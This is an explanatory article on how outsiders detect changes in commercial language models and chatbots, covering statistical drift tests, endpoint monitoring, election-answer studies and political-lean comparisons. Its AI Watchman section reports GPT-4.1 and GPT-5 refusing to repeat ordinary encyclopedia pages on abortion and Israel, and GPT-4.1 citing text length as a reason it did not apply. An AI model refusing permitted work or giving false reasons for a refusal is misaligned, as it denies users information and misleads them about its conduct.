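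Session logs are better evidence of a change than users' memories. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that Claude had shifted from studying code first towards editing it straight away, with less reasoning. InfoQ notes that these symptoms closely fit the three causes Anthropic gave, although the company's report does not confirm all of Laurenzo's claims. Her files could show that Claude's behaviour had changed but could not rule out new weights as the reason, because lower effort, missing reasoning and a weaker model can all leave similar traces.

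Many programmers blamed the model. Willison concluded that their complaints were justified but that the models were not at fault. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), a study of the software that surrounds such models, users of other programming tools often make the same mistake. They regularly report a drop in quality after this software is updated, and consistently attribute it to the model. The five open-source tools in the study change very fast, at rates that exceed two releases a day. The researchers tested 35 successive releases with the same model and found no statistically significant improvement in the share of bugs fixed.

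## How can an outsider tell that a model has changed?

Outsiders cannot inspect a closed model's weights or the servers, settings and filters around it, so they can only send the same prompts on different dates and compare the replies. Since 2023, researchers have made such comparisons far cheaper and more sensitive. They have also become more careful about interpreting differences, partly because of a dispute over GPT-4's answers to questions about prime numbers.

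### The dispute over GPT-4

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4. They asked each one whether 500 numbers were prime and told it to think step by step. The March version got 97.6 percent right and the June version 2.4 percent. They also gave both versions 50 easy programming problems. The share of answers that ran and passed the tests without edits fell from 52 percent to 10 percent.

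Many users already suspected that GPT-4 had got worse, and some headlines asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, as Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* recounts. But Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers were prime. Suppose a model knows nothing about primes, and calls every number prime in March and every number composite (not prime) in June. Its scores would look like this:

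| Test | March | June |
|---|---|---|
| 500 primes | 100% | 0% |
| 500 composites | 0% | 100% |
| All 1,000 numbers | 50% | 50% |

Across all 1,000 numbers, the model does no better than chance in either month, so its ability is unchanged. Its ability seems to have collapsed only when the primes are considered alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor tested the March and June versions of GPT-4 on 500 composite numbers and found that the March version almost always guessed "prime" and the June version almost always guessed "composite". In one transcript, the March version listed the divisors it needed to try, then gave its answer without trying them.

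The real versions were slightly more complicated. When Chen and colleagues revised *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, they added 500 composite numbers chosen at random between 1,000 and 20,000. GPT-4's accuracy on the full set was 84.0 percent in March and 51.1 percent in June, when it called 99.7 percent of the numbers composite. The March score is well above guessing, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's conclusion that the versions were equally bad.

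The choice of composites probably explains most of the disagreement. More than half of the composites in that range are even, and the March version correctly rejected numbers divisible by 2 or 5. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately excluded every number with a factor below 30. So the March version could spot easy composites, but there is little evidence that it could identify hard ones.

The instruction to think step by step also affected the two versions differently. It raised the March version's accuracy from 59.6 to 84.0 percent, but the June version mostly didn't follow it and gave answers about four characters long. The June version's behaviour had clearly changed, but it may still have been able to reason through the problem if prompted differently.

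The programming result has a similar explanation. The June version put formatting marks around its code, which made the code fail when the researchers submitted it unedited. After they removed the extra text, the pass rate was 52 percent in March and 70 percent in June. (That is 26 and 35 problems out of 50, so the improvement may be partly luck.)

A lower score on a fixed prompt is therefore evidence that a model's behaviour has changed, but evidence that it has lost an ability requires a balanced set of questions and prompts that give it a fair chance to succeed. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that this distinction doesn't help users much, since a program that ran GPT-4's code directly would have broken in June either way.

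In the revised study, Chen and colleagues also gave the models 1,506 questions from public opinion polls. GPT-4 answered 97.6 percent of them in March but only 22.1 percent in June. In one example, the June version replied that, as an AI, it had no personal opinions. The older GPT-3.5 answered nearly all the questions both times, but 27 percent of its answers changed. When the researchers ran each GPT-3.5 version twice, the March version gave different answers to 2.8 percent of questions and the June version to 7.0 percent. Variation between runs therefore explains only a small part of the 27 percent.

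None of these snapshots had itself drifted, though any chatbot or alias that moved from one to the next had.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reviews outside studies of drift and reports that none of them states the smallest change it could have detected. In one of those studies, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, through the same alias, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. With newer statistical methods, researchers pay more attention to the smallest change they can detect, and they don't need to know the right answer to any question.

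### Comparing whole answers

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two collections of answers to the same prompts. One comes from the endpoint under test, and the other is a reference, which may come from the same endpoint at an earlier date. If the model is open-weight, meaning anyone can download its weights, the researcher can instead generate the reference by running the model on a private machine.

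The method scores two answers to the same prompt by counting the positions where they have the same token. If each word is one token, "You can vote in May" and "You may vote in June" match in three of five positions. The researcher then averages these scores within each collection and between the two collections, and calculates:

difference = average within the first + average within the second − 2 × average between them

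If the model has not changed, answers from different collections should be as similar, on average, as answers from the same collection. If the average similarity is 3.0 within each collection and 3.0 between them, the difference is zero. If the average between them falls to 2.6, the difference is 0.8 (3.0 + 3.0 − 2 × 2.6).

Even if the model hasn't changed, chance will usually make the result differ a little from zero. A permutation test estimates how large a difference chance could produce. The researcher pools all the answers, shuffles them into two random groups, recalculates the difference and repeats this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the observed one. A small p-value means that random variation is a poor explanation for the observed difference.

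Gao and colleagues tried this on models they had altered themselves. Some added watermarks, which are hidden statistical patterns, to their text. Others had been quantized, meaning their weights were stored with fewer bits to save money. With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the method typically detected an alteration 77.4 percent of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5 percent.

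The test did much worse in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). Cai, Shi and colleagues found that it detected quantization in smaller models less than 20 percent of the time, and usually only about 5 percent, which is no better than its false-alarm rate. They also found large differences between copies of the same model running on different serving software.

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's open-weight Llama models. Answers from 11 of them differed from those of the weights Meta had published. These 11 included all of Perplexity's endpoints, one of which was about as far from the original Llama model as GPT-3.5 Turbo is. The test found no difference for any of Together AI's endpoints. Liang, a co-author, is also a co-founder of Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that the company did not see the results before publication.

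A flagged endpoint was not necessarily worse. On programming problems, the measured distance between two endpoints was only moderately related to the difference in their accuracy.

### Tracking log probabilities

Each of those tests cost less than a dollar, but even small sums add up when a researcher wants to check hundreds of endpoints every hour. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cut the cost by asking for a single token. Their prompt is the letter "x". Along with the one-token reply, the endpoint returns the log probabilities of the five to 20 likeliest tokens, depending on the provider. The researchers collect these numbers in two periods and calculate:

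S = (1/n) Σ |ā_i(1) − ā_i(2)|

Here n is the number of tokens, ā_i(1) is the average log probability of token i in the first period, and ā_i(2) is its average in the second. S is therefore the average size of the shift, ignoring its direction.

Suppose a researcher sends a prompt four times in March and four times in April, and the endpoint returns log probabilities for two tokens, "Yes" and "That". The values vary slightly between requests because of the rounding differences described earlier. In March they average −0.51 and −1.20, or probabilities of 60 and 30 percent. In April they average −0.56 and −1.11, or 57 and 33 percent. The log probabilities shifted by 0.05 and 0.09, so S, the average shift, is 0.07.

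A permutation test again shows whether luck could explain this. There are 70 ways to divide eight responses into two groups of four. If the ordinary fluctuations are about 0.01, only two of those divisions give an S as large as 0.07. These are the real division into March and April and the same division with the labels swapped. The p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03, below the usual threshold of 0.05.

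Eight requests are enough here because each one returns the probabilities directly. A researcher who could see only the first word of each answer would need roughly 4,000 answers from each month to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 57 percent.

The single-letter prompt "x" could reveal a change in how a model answers questions on a particular subject, such as medicine. This is because most changes to a model, including extra training on one subject, alter weights that it uses for everything. Prompts of up to 33 tokens worked only slightly better than "x".

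Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues took five small open-weight models and altered each in 58 ways. The mildest alterations included a single step of extra training and the deletion of about a thousandth of the weights. The researchers compared how well log-probability tracking, model equality testing and a quiz of 100 multiple-choice algebra questions detected the changes. The detection score below is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher reading than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

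| Method | Detection score | Smallest share of deleted weights reliably detected | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model equality testing | 0.67 | 1/2 | $146 |
| Algebra quiz | 0.88 | 1/16 | $332 |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.92 | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |

The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and one round of prompts an hour. Since each comparison used ten rounds from before and ten from after, a researcher on this schedule would need about ten hours of new data to test for a change. The gap between 0.92 and 0.88 is small enough to be due to chance. The clear advantages of log-probability tracking are its low price and its sensitivity to small changes.

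Its main drawback is that many endpoints don't return log probabilities. Only 23 percent of the working endpoints on OpenRouter did so when the researchers checked, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra does not. Providers can also make one-token requests impossible. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models for customers using OpenRouter, but not for those using its own service.

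### Prompts on which two tokens are tied

In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues detect model changes with similar sensitivity from the text alone. They set the temperature as low as possible and use border inputs, prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied.

This works because the sampling formula sets the odds between two tokens at exp(gap/T) to one, where the gap is the difference between their logits and T is the temperature. Suppose a small change to the model widens every gap by 0.01.

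| Prompt | Temperature | Leader's probability before | Leader's probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied (gap 0 to 0.01) | 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| Tied (gap 0 to 0.01) | 0.001 | 50% | 99.995% |
| Not tied (gap 0.70 to 0.71) | 1 | 66.8% | 67.0% |
| Not tied (gap 0.70 to 0.71) | 0.001 | Almost exactly 100% | Almost exactly 100% |

At a temperature of 1, the change is nearly invisible on both prompts. At 0.001, it is still invisible on the ordinary prompt, where the model gives its most likely answer every time, both before and after the change. On the tied prompt, the model splits evenly between the tied answers before the change and gives one of them almost every time afterward.

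Exact ties should almost never happen in theory, but rounding makes them fairly common. When two tokens tie, the numerical noise that makes answers hard to repeat at temperature zero can change which one the model picks. The researchers can therefore find border inputs without seeing any probabilities. They send short random prompts three times each and keep those that produce more than one first token.

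They then record 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. For every later check they need only three answers to each. If a prompt is still evenly tied, its three answers will all agree a quarter of the time by luck. All five prompts will do so only about once in a thousand checks. If every prompt now gives a single answer, the endpoint has very probably changed. (This assumes that the answers are independent, which requests sent close together may not be.)

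On an extended version of the earlier benchmark, this method reached a detection score of 0.90, with hourly checks costing $2.20 a year. The next best method that uses only text output, model equality testing at temperature zero, reached 0.88 and cost $67.

Border inputs were easy to find. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues searched 131 commercial endpoints, which served 78 models from 34 providers. Using 1,000 prompts per endpoint, they found at least one border input on 73 percent of the endpoints. The figure rose to 78 percent when they used 2,000 prompts and included reasoning models. The method failed on two endpoints because they hid the model's reasoning, including the first token. A border input for one model is unlikely to work on another, so researchers may have to search again after each change.

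### How often do endpoints change?

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues ran log-probability tracking every hour on 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months in 2025. With so many tests, the usual significance threshold of 0.05 would have produced more than 200 false alarms a day. They therefore reported a change only when S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1.0 means the tokens' probabilities have typically risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The shift of 0.07 in the example above would not have counted.

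Even this strict rule flagged 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. The true number is probably higher because the rule ignores small changes.

| Provider | Endpoints | Combined tracking time (years) | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
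| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Of the 37 changes, 34 affected open-weight models, partly because roughly four-fifths of the endpoints served such models. The published file stays the same, but each company that serves it chooses its own hardware, software and number format. The changes may surprise users who expect models with published weights to be the most stable kind.

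The result for OpenAI is meaningful because the researchers would have seen about six changes if its 19 endpoints had changed at the average rate. But they tested OpenAI's endpoints, not ChatGPT, where the company has repeatedly replaced models without renaming them.

The border-input researchers found a higher rate of lasting changes. Before their search of 131 endpoints, they monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier list once a day for 23 days and identified eight such changes, or about 2.4 per endpoint per year. The difference from 0.86 may be due to a more sensitive method, but the study was short and favoured cheap endpoints.

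Stability also varies between companies that serve the same model. In *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026) send 800 short requests to an endpoint every few hours and compare the answers with an earlier set. In November 2025 they followed the open-weight model Kimi K2 at several providers. They detected no change at Moonshot, the company that made the model, but at DeepInfra nearly every new set of answers differed enough to count as a change. An endpoint like that may have no stable behavior to begin with, in which case it is misleading to call these differences changes.

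Leshin and colleagues also tested their system on a model they controlled. It detected a new model, a newer version, different serving software and quantization at the next check. When they lowered the temperature from 0.7 to 0.6, the system took 18 checks to detect the change. So a mild change can go unnoticed for a while even under frequent monitoring.

### What happens after an alarm

Researchers know when they have altered a model in the laboratory, but they usually can't confirm whether a model on a commercial endpoint has changed, so they can't calculate how many alarms are false or how many changes they missed. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues asked some of the providers about early detections on their endpoints. Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Fireworks and xAI did not reply.

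Outside confirmation is therefore rare. One of the eight changes found with border inputs matched a public notice from Together AI, which had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to a different, larger one. Leshin and colleagues detected another change in December 2025, and the provider, Parasail, confirmed that it had moved to different hardware after a machine failed.

Those two cases had very different causes, but an alarm would not have distinguished them. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found the same problem with relays, companies that resell access to other firms' models. They repeatedly ask a relay to choose from short lists of items such as letters, numbers or colours, and compare its choices with those of a trusted endpoint. A check takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048. It detects substituted models well,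 but for some models a minor change of settings also triggers it.

If the auditor has a list of possible substitute models, Miao and colleagues' method can estimate which one best matches the relay's answers. The method identified substitutes accurately in simulations. It would not identify a cause missing from the list, such as a hidden instruction in the system prompt.

An alarm also doesn't show whether users would notice the change. One of the changes at Chutes seems to have been superficial, because the text of the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. Researchers can't tell from a reply to the letter "x" whether a chatbot has become less accurate, more cautious or more partisan. To find out, they have to ask relevant questions many times and compare the answers with those recorded before the alarm. Developers can do the same with a test suite for their own application.

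The cheap methods are useful mainly for showing when to make this more expensive comparison. Detecting no change is weaker evidence than detecting one, particularly for chat apps, because changes like those in Claude Code in spring 2026 can leave the endpoints untouched.

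## Did political answers change during an election while the questions stayed the same?

Some answers changed, but the best-documented changes were slight differences in wording, and only one of them has a known cause. The evidence comes mainly from two projects that repeatedly asked models about political subjects and kept the answers. One followed 12 models through the 2024 US presidential campaign. The other, AI Watchman, began in 2025 and tracks which social issues lead models to refuse a request.

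### Four months of election questions

For *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues wrote 573 questions about the election and asked the models most of them almost every day from July 23 to November 12, 2024. They asked each question plainly and in 21 variants, some of which added an instruction or a statement about the user, such as "I am a Democrat". With 32 control questions, there were 12,638 prompts in total. *Peering inside political AI*, a summary from MIT CSAIL, one of the university laboratories involved, reports more than 16 million responses.

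| Kind of question | Number | Example | What a lasting change in the answers suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeless | 158 | Who is eligible to vote in the US presidential election? | A change in the model or the software around it |
| Topical | 415 | Which candidate do voters think will handle the economy best? | Such a change, or events in the campaign |
| Control | 32 | A school maths problem or a medical exam question | A general change that has nothing to do with the election |

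Cen and colleagues call the timeless questions "endogenous" and the topical ones "exogenous". Only 45 of the timeless questions are about the election. The other 113 are about the models themselves, such as whether they tend to give short responses. The researchers asked those 113 and the control questions just once a week.

Eight of the models (three Claude models, four GPT models and Gemini 1.0 Pro) had no internet access. They could not read the news, so the campaign cannot directly explain a lasting change in their answers, even to a topical question. Perplexity's model came with web search, and the researchers built the remaining three by attaching Google search to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Gemini.

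The researchers sent all the questions to endpoints rather than chat apps, partly because the apps limited the number of messages and personalised their answers. The study is so only indirect evidence of what voters saw in ChatGPT. For the eight offline models, the researchers set the temperature to zero, asked for answers of at most 100 words and cut every answer off at 128 tokens.

### How the study measured change

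Since nobody could read 16 million answers, the researchers used software to turn each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. For each model and question, they averaged the embeddings over the whole period. They then calculated how far each day's answer was from that average, using the cosine distance:

distance = 1 − (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

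Here u is the day's embedding and v is the average. The product u · v multiplies the matching numbers and adds up the results. ‖u‖ and ‖v‖ are the lengths of the two lists drawn as arrows. A distance of 0 means the arrows point the same way, and a distance of 1 means they are at right angles.

The real embeddings have 384 numbers, but this example uses two for simplicity. Suppose a model gives answer A, with the embedding (1, 0), every day through September 2, then switches permanently to an unrelated answer B, with the embedding (0, 1). A covers 42 of the 113 days and B covers 71, so the average is about (0.37, 0.63). The distance from the average is 0.49 for A and 0.14 for B. A graph of the distances drops sharply on September 3 and stays low, which is a step change.

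The graph drops only because B lasted longer than A. If the model had switched on September 17, the distances would have been 0.30 and 0.29, and the graph would have barely changed. The method can therefore miss a complete and permanent change of answer that happens near the middle of the period.

### Small steps on three dates

Cen and colleagues found step changes in chatbots' answers on September 3, September 24 and October 2, 2024. They can explain only the last. They were using the alias for GPT-4o, which switched from the May snapshot to the August one around October 2. As expected, that step appeared only in GPT-4o's answers, which is good evidence that the method can detect a real change of model.

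The September 3 step appeared in several Claude and GPT models. It was prominent for prediction and exit-poll questions but not for questions about the election process. For example, the researchers asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet how the popular vote would split by gender. Before September 3, a typical answer began "It's not possible to accurately predict specific vote percentages", and afterward it began "I apologize, but I cannot predict future election results with any certainty". The next two sentences, about complex factors and unreliable polls, were identical in both.

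A voter would have learned nothing from either version. The later one was also out of date, because it said Harris was not a confirmed nominee, almost a month after the Democrats nominated her on August 5.

The September 24 examples, also from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are a little more political. When the researchers asked the model to predict an exit poll about Harris, its comment on the figures changed from "a net unfavorable rating" to "the challenges she faces in public perception". In an answer about voting by income, the model still declined to give percentages but added that lower-income voters may lean Democratic. The first answer changed between September 23 and 24 and the second between September 24 and 25, so at least one of these changes may be run-to-run variation rather than part of the step.

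Answers also varied irregularly between the steps, and Gemini 1.0 Pro's varied more than Claude 3 Haiku's. When asked about recent stories on Joe Biden, Gemini once led with his falling approval ratings and the investigation into his son's business dealings. On a later date it listed classified documents, his age and the economy, and neither answer seemed to follow the news.

Cen and colleagues could not identify the source of this variation. They ruled out randomness inside the models because the temperature was zero, but rounding differences from processing requests in batches probably explain at least some of it.

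### What happened on September 3?

It would be a strange coincidence if Anthropic and OpenAI had both changed several models on the same day. Both companies might have tightened their election safeguards as the vote approached, and Cen and colleagues suggest that campaign events may have prompted such updates. But the researchers had requested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku by dated snapshot, so new weights probably don't explain the changes in those two models, though a new filter could.

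The Claude and GPT models did share the researchers' own query software. According to a footnote in the study, the Perplexity endpoint changed on September 3 from a model with "32k" in its name to one with "128k". Someone had to enter the new name, so the researchers were probably editing their setup around then. If they also updated a software library or changed the system prompt, the answers from several companies' models could have changed at once. Cen and colleagues do not discuss or rule out this possibility.

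The models with Google search provide some support for it. The researchers queried them through a different program, LangChain, while the offline models went through SGLang. The September 3 step appears in the topical answers of offline GPT-4o but not in those of GPT-4o with search. A change in GPT-4o itself should have affected both. GPT-4o with search did show a step on October 2, when the snapshot changed, so a model change could show up in its answers. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the two versions had different prompts and the 128-token limit cut off many of the search answers before they reached the point.

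There is also evidence against a software fault. Gemini's questions went through SGLang too, and its answers show no step on September 3, though they were noisy enough that a small step might have been hard to see. A general fault might also have been expected to affect answers to questions about the election process.

The control questions could help settle this. If the maths and medical answers also shifted on September 3, the cause was probably general; otherwise, a change in election safeguards would be more plausible. Cen and colleagues do not report what happened to the control answers on that date, but they have published the data, so anyone can check. For now, the change in recorded answers on September 3 is weak evidence that any company changed its models.

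### Distance has no political direction

The step changes can't show whether any model moved to the left or the right, because cosine distance is the same in both directions. A switch from saying that voters trust Harris on the economy to saying that they trust Trump produces the same distance as the opposite switch. A new apology at the start of an answer also adds to the distance, though it favours nobody.

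Cen and colleagues studied chatbot replies to questions about which candidate was the most trustworthy, competent or divisive, among 27 traits. They had GPT-4o mini rate how strongly each reply pointed to Trump, Harris, Biden, someone else or no clear answer. They then compared the replies up to August 5 with those after it.

Biden's share fell for almost every trait except "incompetent". MIT CSAIL notes that his share of "compassionate" went mostly to Harris, while his share of "trustworthy" went mostly to Trump. But the researchers had scaled the three candidates' shares to add up to 100, so when Biden's share fell, the other two's combined share had to rise, even if the models described Harris and Trump no more favorably than before. The averages also include models with web search, which could find news that Biden had left the race. The comparison divides the data at August 5, so it can't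 show whether the September steps helped either candidate.

### Which topics do models refuse?

AI Watchman measures refusals, which are easier to interpret than distances. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) took 401 topics from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, and added 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched the 421 topics to 3,121 Wikipedia pages and used one fixed version of each page so that later edits could not affect the results.

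About every two weeks, their software sends a model the words "repeat after me:" followed by the text of a page. Replies that contain an error code or a phrase such as "I can't repeat" count as refusals. The project covers GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek, a Chinese model that it tests in English and Chinese. It also sends the pages to OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a filter that flags harmful text.

Average refusal rates ranged from 1.2 percent for GPT-5 to 3.9 percent for GPT-4.1. On the Chinese topics, DeepSeek refused about 31 percent of the time and GPT-5 0.4 percent. The counts for OpenAI's systems in late summer 2025 were as follows. (A full run has 3,774 entries, apparently because some pages count under several topics.)

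| System | Run finished | Entries tested | Refused or flagged | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | August 18 | 2,650 | 95 | 3.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | August 26 | 3,774 | 183 | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | September 1 | 3,774 | 194 | 5.1% |
| GPT-5 | August 15 | 3,774 | 29 | 0.8% |
| GPT-5 | August 29 | 2,650 | 28 | 1.1% |
| GPT-5 | September 2 | 3,774 | 44 | 1.2% |
| Moderation endpoint | August 18 | 3,774 | 89 | 2.4% |
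| Moderation endpoint | September 1 | 3,774 | 90 | 2.4% |

The moderation endpoint's results hardly changed, which makes it unlikely that the pages themselves caused the rises for the two GPT models.

Few people ask a chatbot to recite an encyclopedia page, and a model that refuses may still answer an ordinary question on the same subject. The reasons models give for refusing are also unreliable. GPT-4.1 gave the length of the text as its reason in about 70 percent of its refusals. One of these was for a page on the persecution of Uyghurs in China, but Dai and colleagues found more than 380 cases in which the model had repeated a longer page.

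Counting refusals can also miss a politically important change. In February 2025, during early testing, DeepSeek refused to repeat Wikipedia's text about Taiwan. In April it replied with a different text, describing Taiwan as an "inalienable part of China". Under AI Watchman's rules only the February reply is a refusal, so the change would look like DeepSeek becoming more willing to discuss Taiwan. Two replies are too few to establish drift, but they show why a falling refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean users are getting more information.

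### Israel and abortion

Between August 18 and September 1, 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the topic "Israel Global Image" rose from 20 to 60 percent. Dai and colleagues do not say how many pages these percentages are based on, but each topic has about ten at most, so the rise probably amounts to about four pages. The August 18 run was also incomplete, so the 20 percent may be based on even fewer pages. GPT-5 and the moderation endpoint showed no such rise.

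GPT-5 refused none of the pages on abortion until the run that finished on September 2, when it refused two of them (20 percent), "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion". The reasons in its output were "potentially dangerous procedural details" and "detailed medical instructions or dosages". About a week later, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for the abortion pages reached 30 percent, when it refused "History of abortion", "Abortion" and "Abortion in the United States".

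Two refusals on the same topic could easily be a coincidence. GPT-5 refused 44 entries in that run. If those refusals had been spread randomly across 421 topics with about nine pages each, around two topics would have had at least two refusals. Abortion also stands out on the project's graphs because it has its own category, while most categories combine several topics, which dilutes a change in any one of them.

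Dai and colleagues checked the abortion result by sending some of the prompts another 100 times each, apparently all to GPT-4.1. It refused "History of abortion" every time and "Abortion" 88 times. It never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page included as a control. If GPT-4.1 had been as likely to refuse "Abortion" in the two previous full runs, the chance of it refusing in neither would have been only about 1.4 percent. The rise in GPT-4.1's refusals was therefore probably real, as Dai and colleagues concluded, but the evidence for GPT-5 is much weaker.

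GPT-4.1 also refused "Anti-abortion movements" in 75 of 100 repeats, although it had not refused that page in the regular runs. A test with only one request per page would miss such a refusal a quarter of the time. The result suggests that the subject of abortion triggered GPT-4.1's refusals, rather than a bias toward one side of the dispute.

### Why the news is a poor guide to the cause

Both rises coincided with news. In late August, negotiators were discussing a ceasefire in Gaza. On September 3, Texas legislators passed a bill that lets private individuals sue distributors of abortion medication. Dai and colleagues suggest that OpenAI may have been responding to political pressure, though they acknowledge that chance or another update could also explain the patterns.

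The dates are weaker evidence for the Texas explanation than they seem. GPT-5's run finished the day before the bill passed, and a round of queries takes about ten days, so the model may have refused the two pages well before the vote. OpenAI could have reacted to the earlier debate, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

It is also easy to find a news event that matches a change after the fact. Pew polls people on these topics because they are disputed, and with 421 topics tracked, a rise in refusals on almost any of them will coincide with some relevant event. The match would be stronger evidence if the researchers had named the event and the expected change in advance, or if refusals rose repeatedly after similar events. A change at OpenAI also need not have been political. For example, a stricter rule about medical dosages could have caused refusals on the abortion pages even if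 no one had made a decision about abortion.

Metaxa, who co-created AI Watchman, and Engler revisited these results in August 2026. They now say only that refusals on Israel "may have" increased substantially. They add that GPT-5's abortion refusals returned to their usual level a week later. A rise that disappears within a week isn't drift and would be odd for a settled company policy, though it could have been a brief experiment. Metaxa and Engler say the data cannot prove a cause, but they think the changes may reflect internal policy decisions.

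They also recommend repeating each prompt 15 to 25 times. With 20 repeats, a page that GPT-4.1 refuses 75 percent of the time would typically produce 13 to 17 refusals, so a change from a rate near zero would be obvious. The obstacle is the price, since one run of GPT-5 cost Dai and colleagues $150 to $210, and 20 repeats of every prompt would cost $3,000 to $4,200.

Factual errors are easier to judge, and the most recent tests found fewer of them. CyberScoop reports that a nonprofit collected nearly 1,000 answers about elections from ChatGPT and Google's AI in swing states. In 2025, 8.2 percent of ChatGPT's answers and 6.9 percent of Google's contained errors, such as missing candidates or wrong polling places. The nonprofit found no errors in follow-up tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan in 2026. The later tests covered fewer states, so the two rounds are not exactly comparable.

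## Have newer versions moved to the left or the right?

The 2024 election study could show that answers had changed, but not whether they had moved left or right. Researchers measure direction by asking successive versions of a model the same political questions and placing the answers on a left-right scale. Several studies found newer versions less left-leaning than older ones, while two found them further left. Hedging may explain part of this disagreement, because a model that gives more neutral answers can seem to move right without changing any of its positions.

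Most of these studies compare models with different names, so they don't measure drift in any one model. The differences still matter to people who keep using ChatGPT while OpenAI replaces the model behind it.

### Studies that found a shift to the right

For *Changing Tunes*, a workshop paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same 200 questions every week for 36 weeks. The questions covered 12 political topics and came from real changes in regulation. The models generally stayed neutral, but their answers moved somewhat to the right and became more hedged over time. The shifts often coincided with new releases and were larger for some topics and models than for others. The abstract describes the movement as small but gives no figure.

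Most of the other studies use the Political Compass, an online quiz with 62 statements to agree or disagree with, strongly or otherwise. It gives two scores between −10 and +10. On the economic axis, negative scores are left-wing. On the social axis, negative scores are libertarian and positive ones authoritarian. (Such quizzes are a crude measure, for reasons the next section explains.)

Weber, Rutinowski and colleagues (2024), in *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?*, gave the quiz 100 times each to March 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 averaged −6.59 on the economic axis and −6.07 on the social axis. GPT-4 averaged −5.40 and −4.73, a little over one point closer to the centre on each axis. The difference was far too consistent to be luck, but Weber and colleagues considered it negligible.

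Yifei Liu, Yuang Panwang and Chao Gu used the same quiz in *"Turning right?"* (2025) to compare several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Hedrih's *ChatGPT is shifting rightwards politically* (2025) reports that they sent the questions from three accounts, kept earlier answers from influencing later ones and left the randomness at its default setting. Every version scored as left-wing and libertarian, but the newer ones were further right than the older ones. Euronews (2025) reports that the researchers repeated the questions more than 3,000 times with each model and called the shift significant.

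With that many repeats, even a tiny shift can be statistically significant. GPT-3.5's economic score had a standard deviation of 0.78 in Weber and colleagues' tests. If that is typical, 3,000 runs of each version would be enough to detect a difference of about 0.04 points on the 20-point scale.

Some of the same researchers later extended the comparison to GPT-4o and GPT-5.2. In *Evaluating Biases in Large Language Models Over Time*, Aksoy, Weber and colleagues (2026) used dated versions, several wordings of each prompt and 4,000 generated answers. They found clear political shifts between versions. Newer models appeared less left-leaning, though still biased. The abstract describes the newer models as a group, so it doesn't show where GPT-5.2 falls.

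### Studies that found a shift to the left

*Same Model, Different Politics?* (Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri, 2026) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 on the Political Compass in English and Spanish, and found GPT-5.2 furthest left in both languages. *POW* (Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, 2025) had 27 models write a short essay on each statement, and used GPT-3.5 Turbo to rate how strongly each essay agreed with the statement. It concluded that the later models from most companies were further left and more libertarian. On the economic axis, for example, Meta's Llama 2 scored −2.0, Llama 3 scored −4.6 and Llama 4 scored −6.4.

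The table shows the scores for OpenAI's models, with the economic score first and the social score second.

| Model | Weber and colleagues, multiple choice | Azzopardi and Moshfeghi, essays | Levy Yeyati and colleagues, English | Levy Yeyati and colleagues, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | −6.59 / −6.07 | −3.0 / −6.4 | −2.77 / −4.15 | −1.72 / −4.24 |
| GPT-4 | −5.40 / −4.73 | −0.6 / −0.5 | | |
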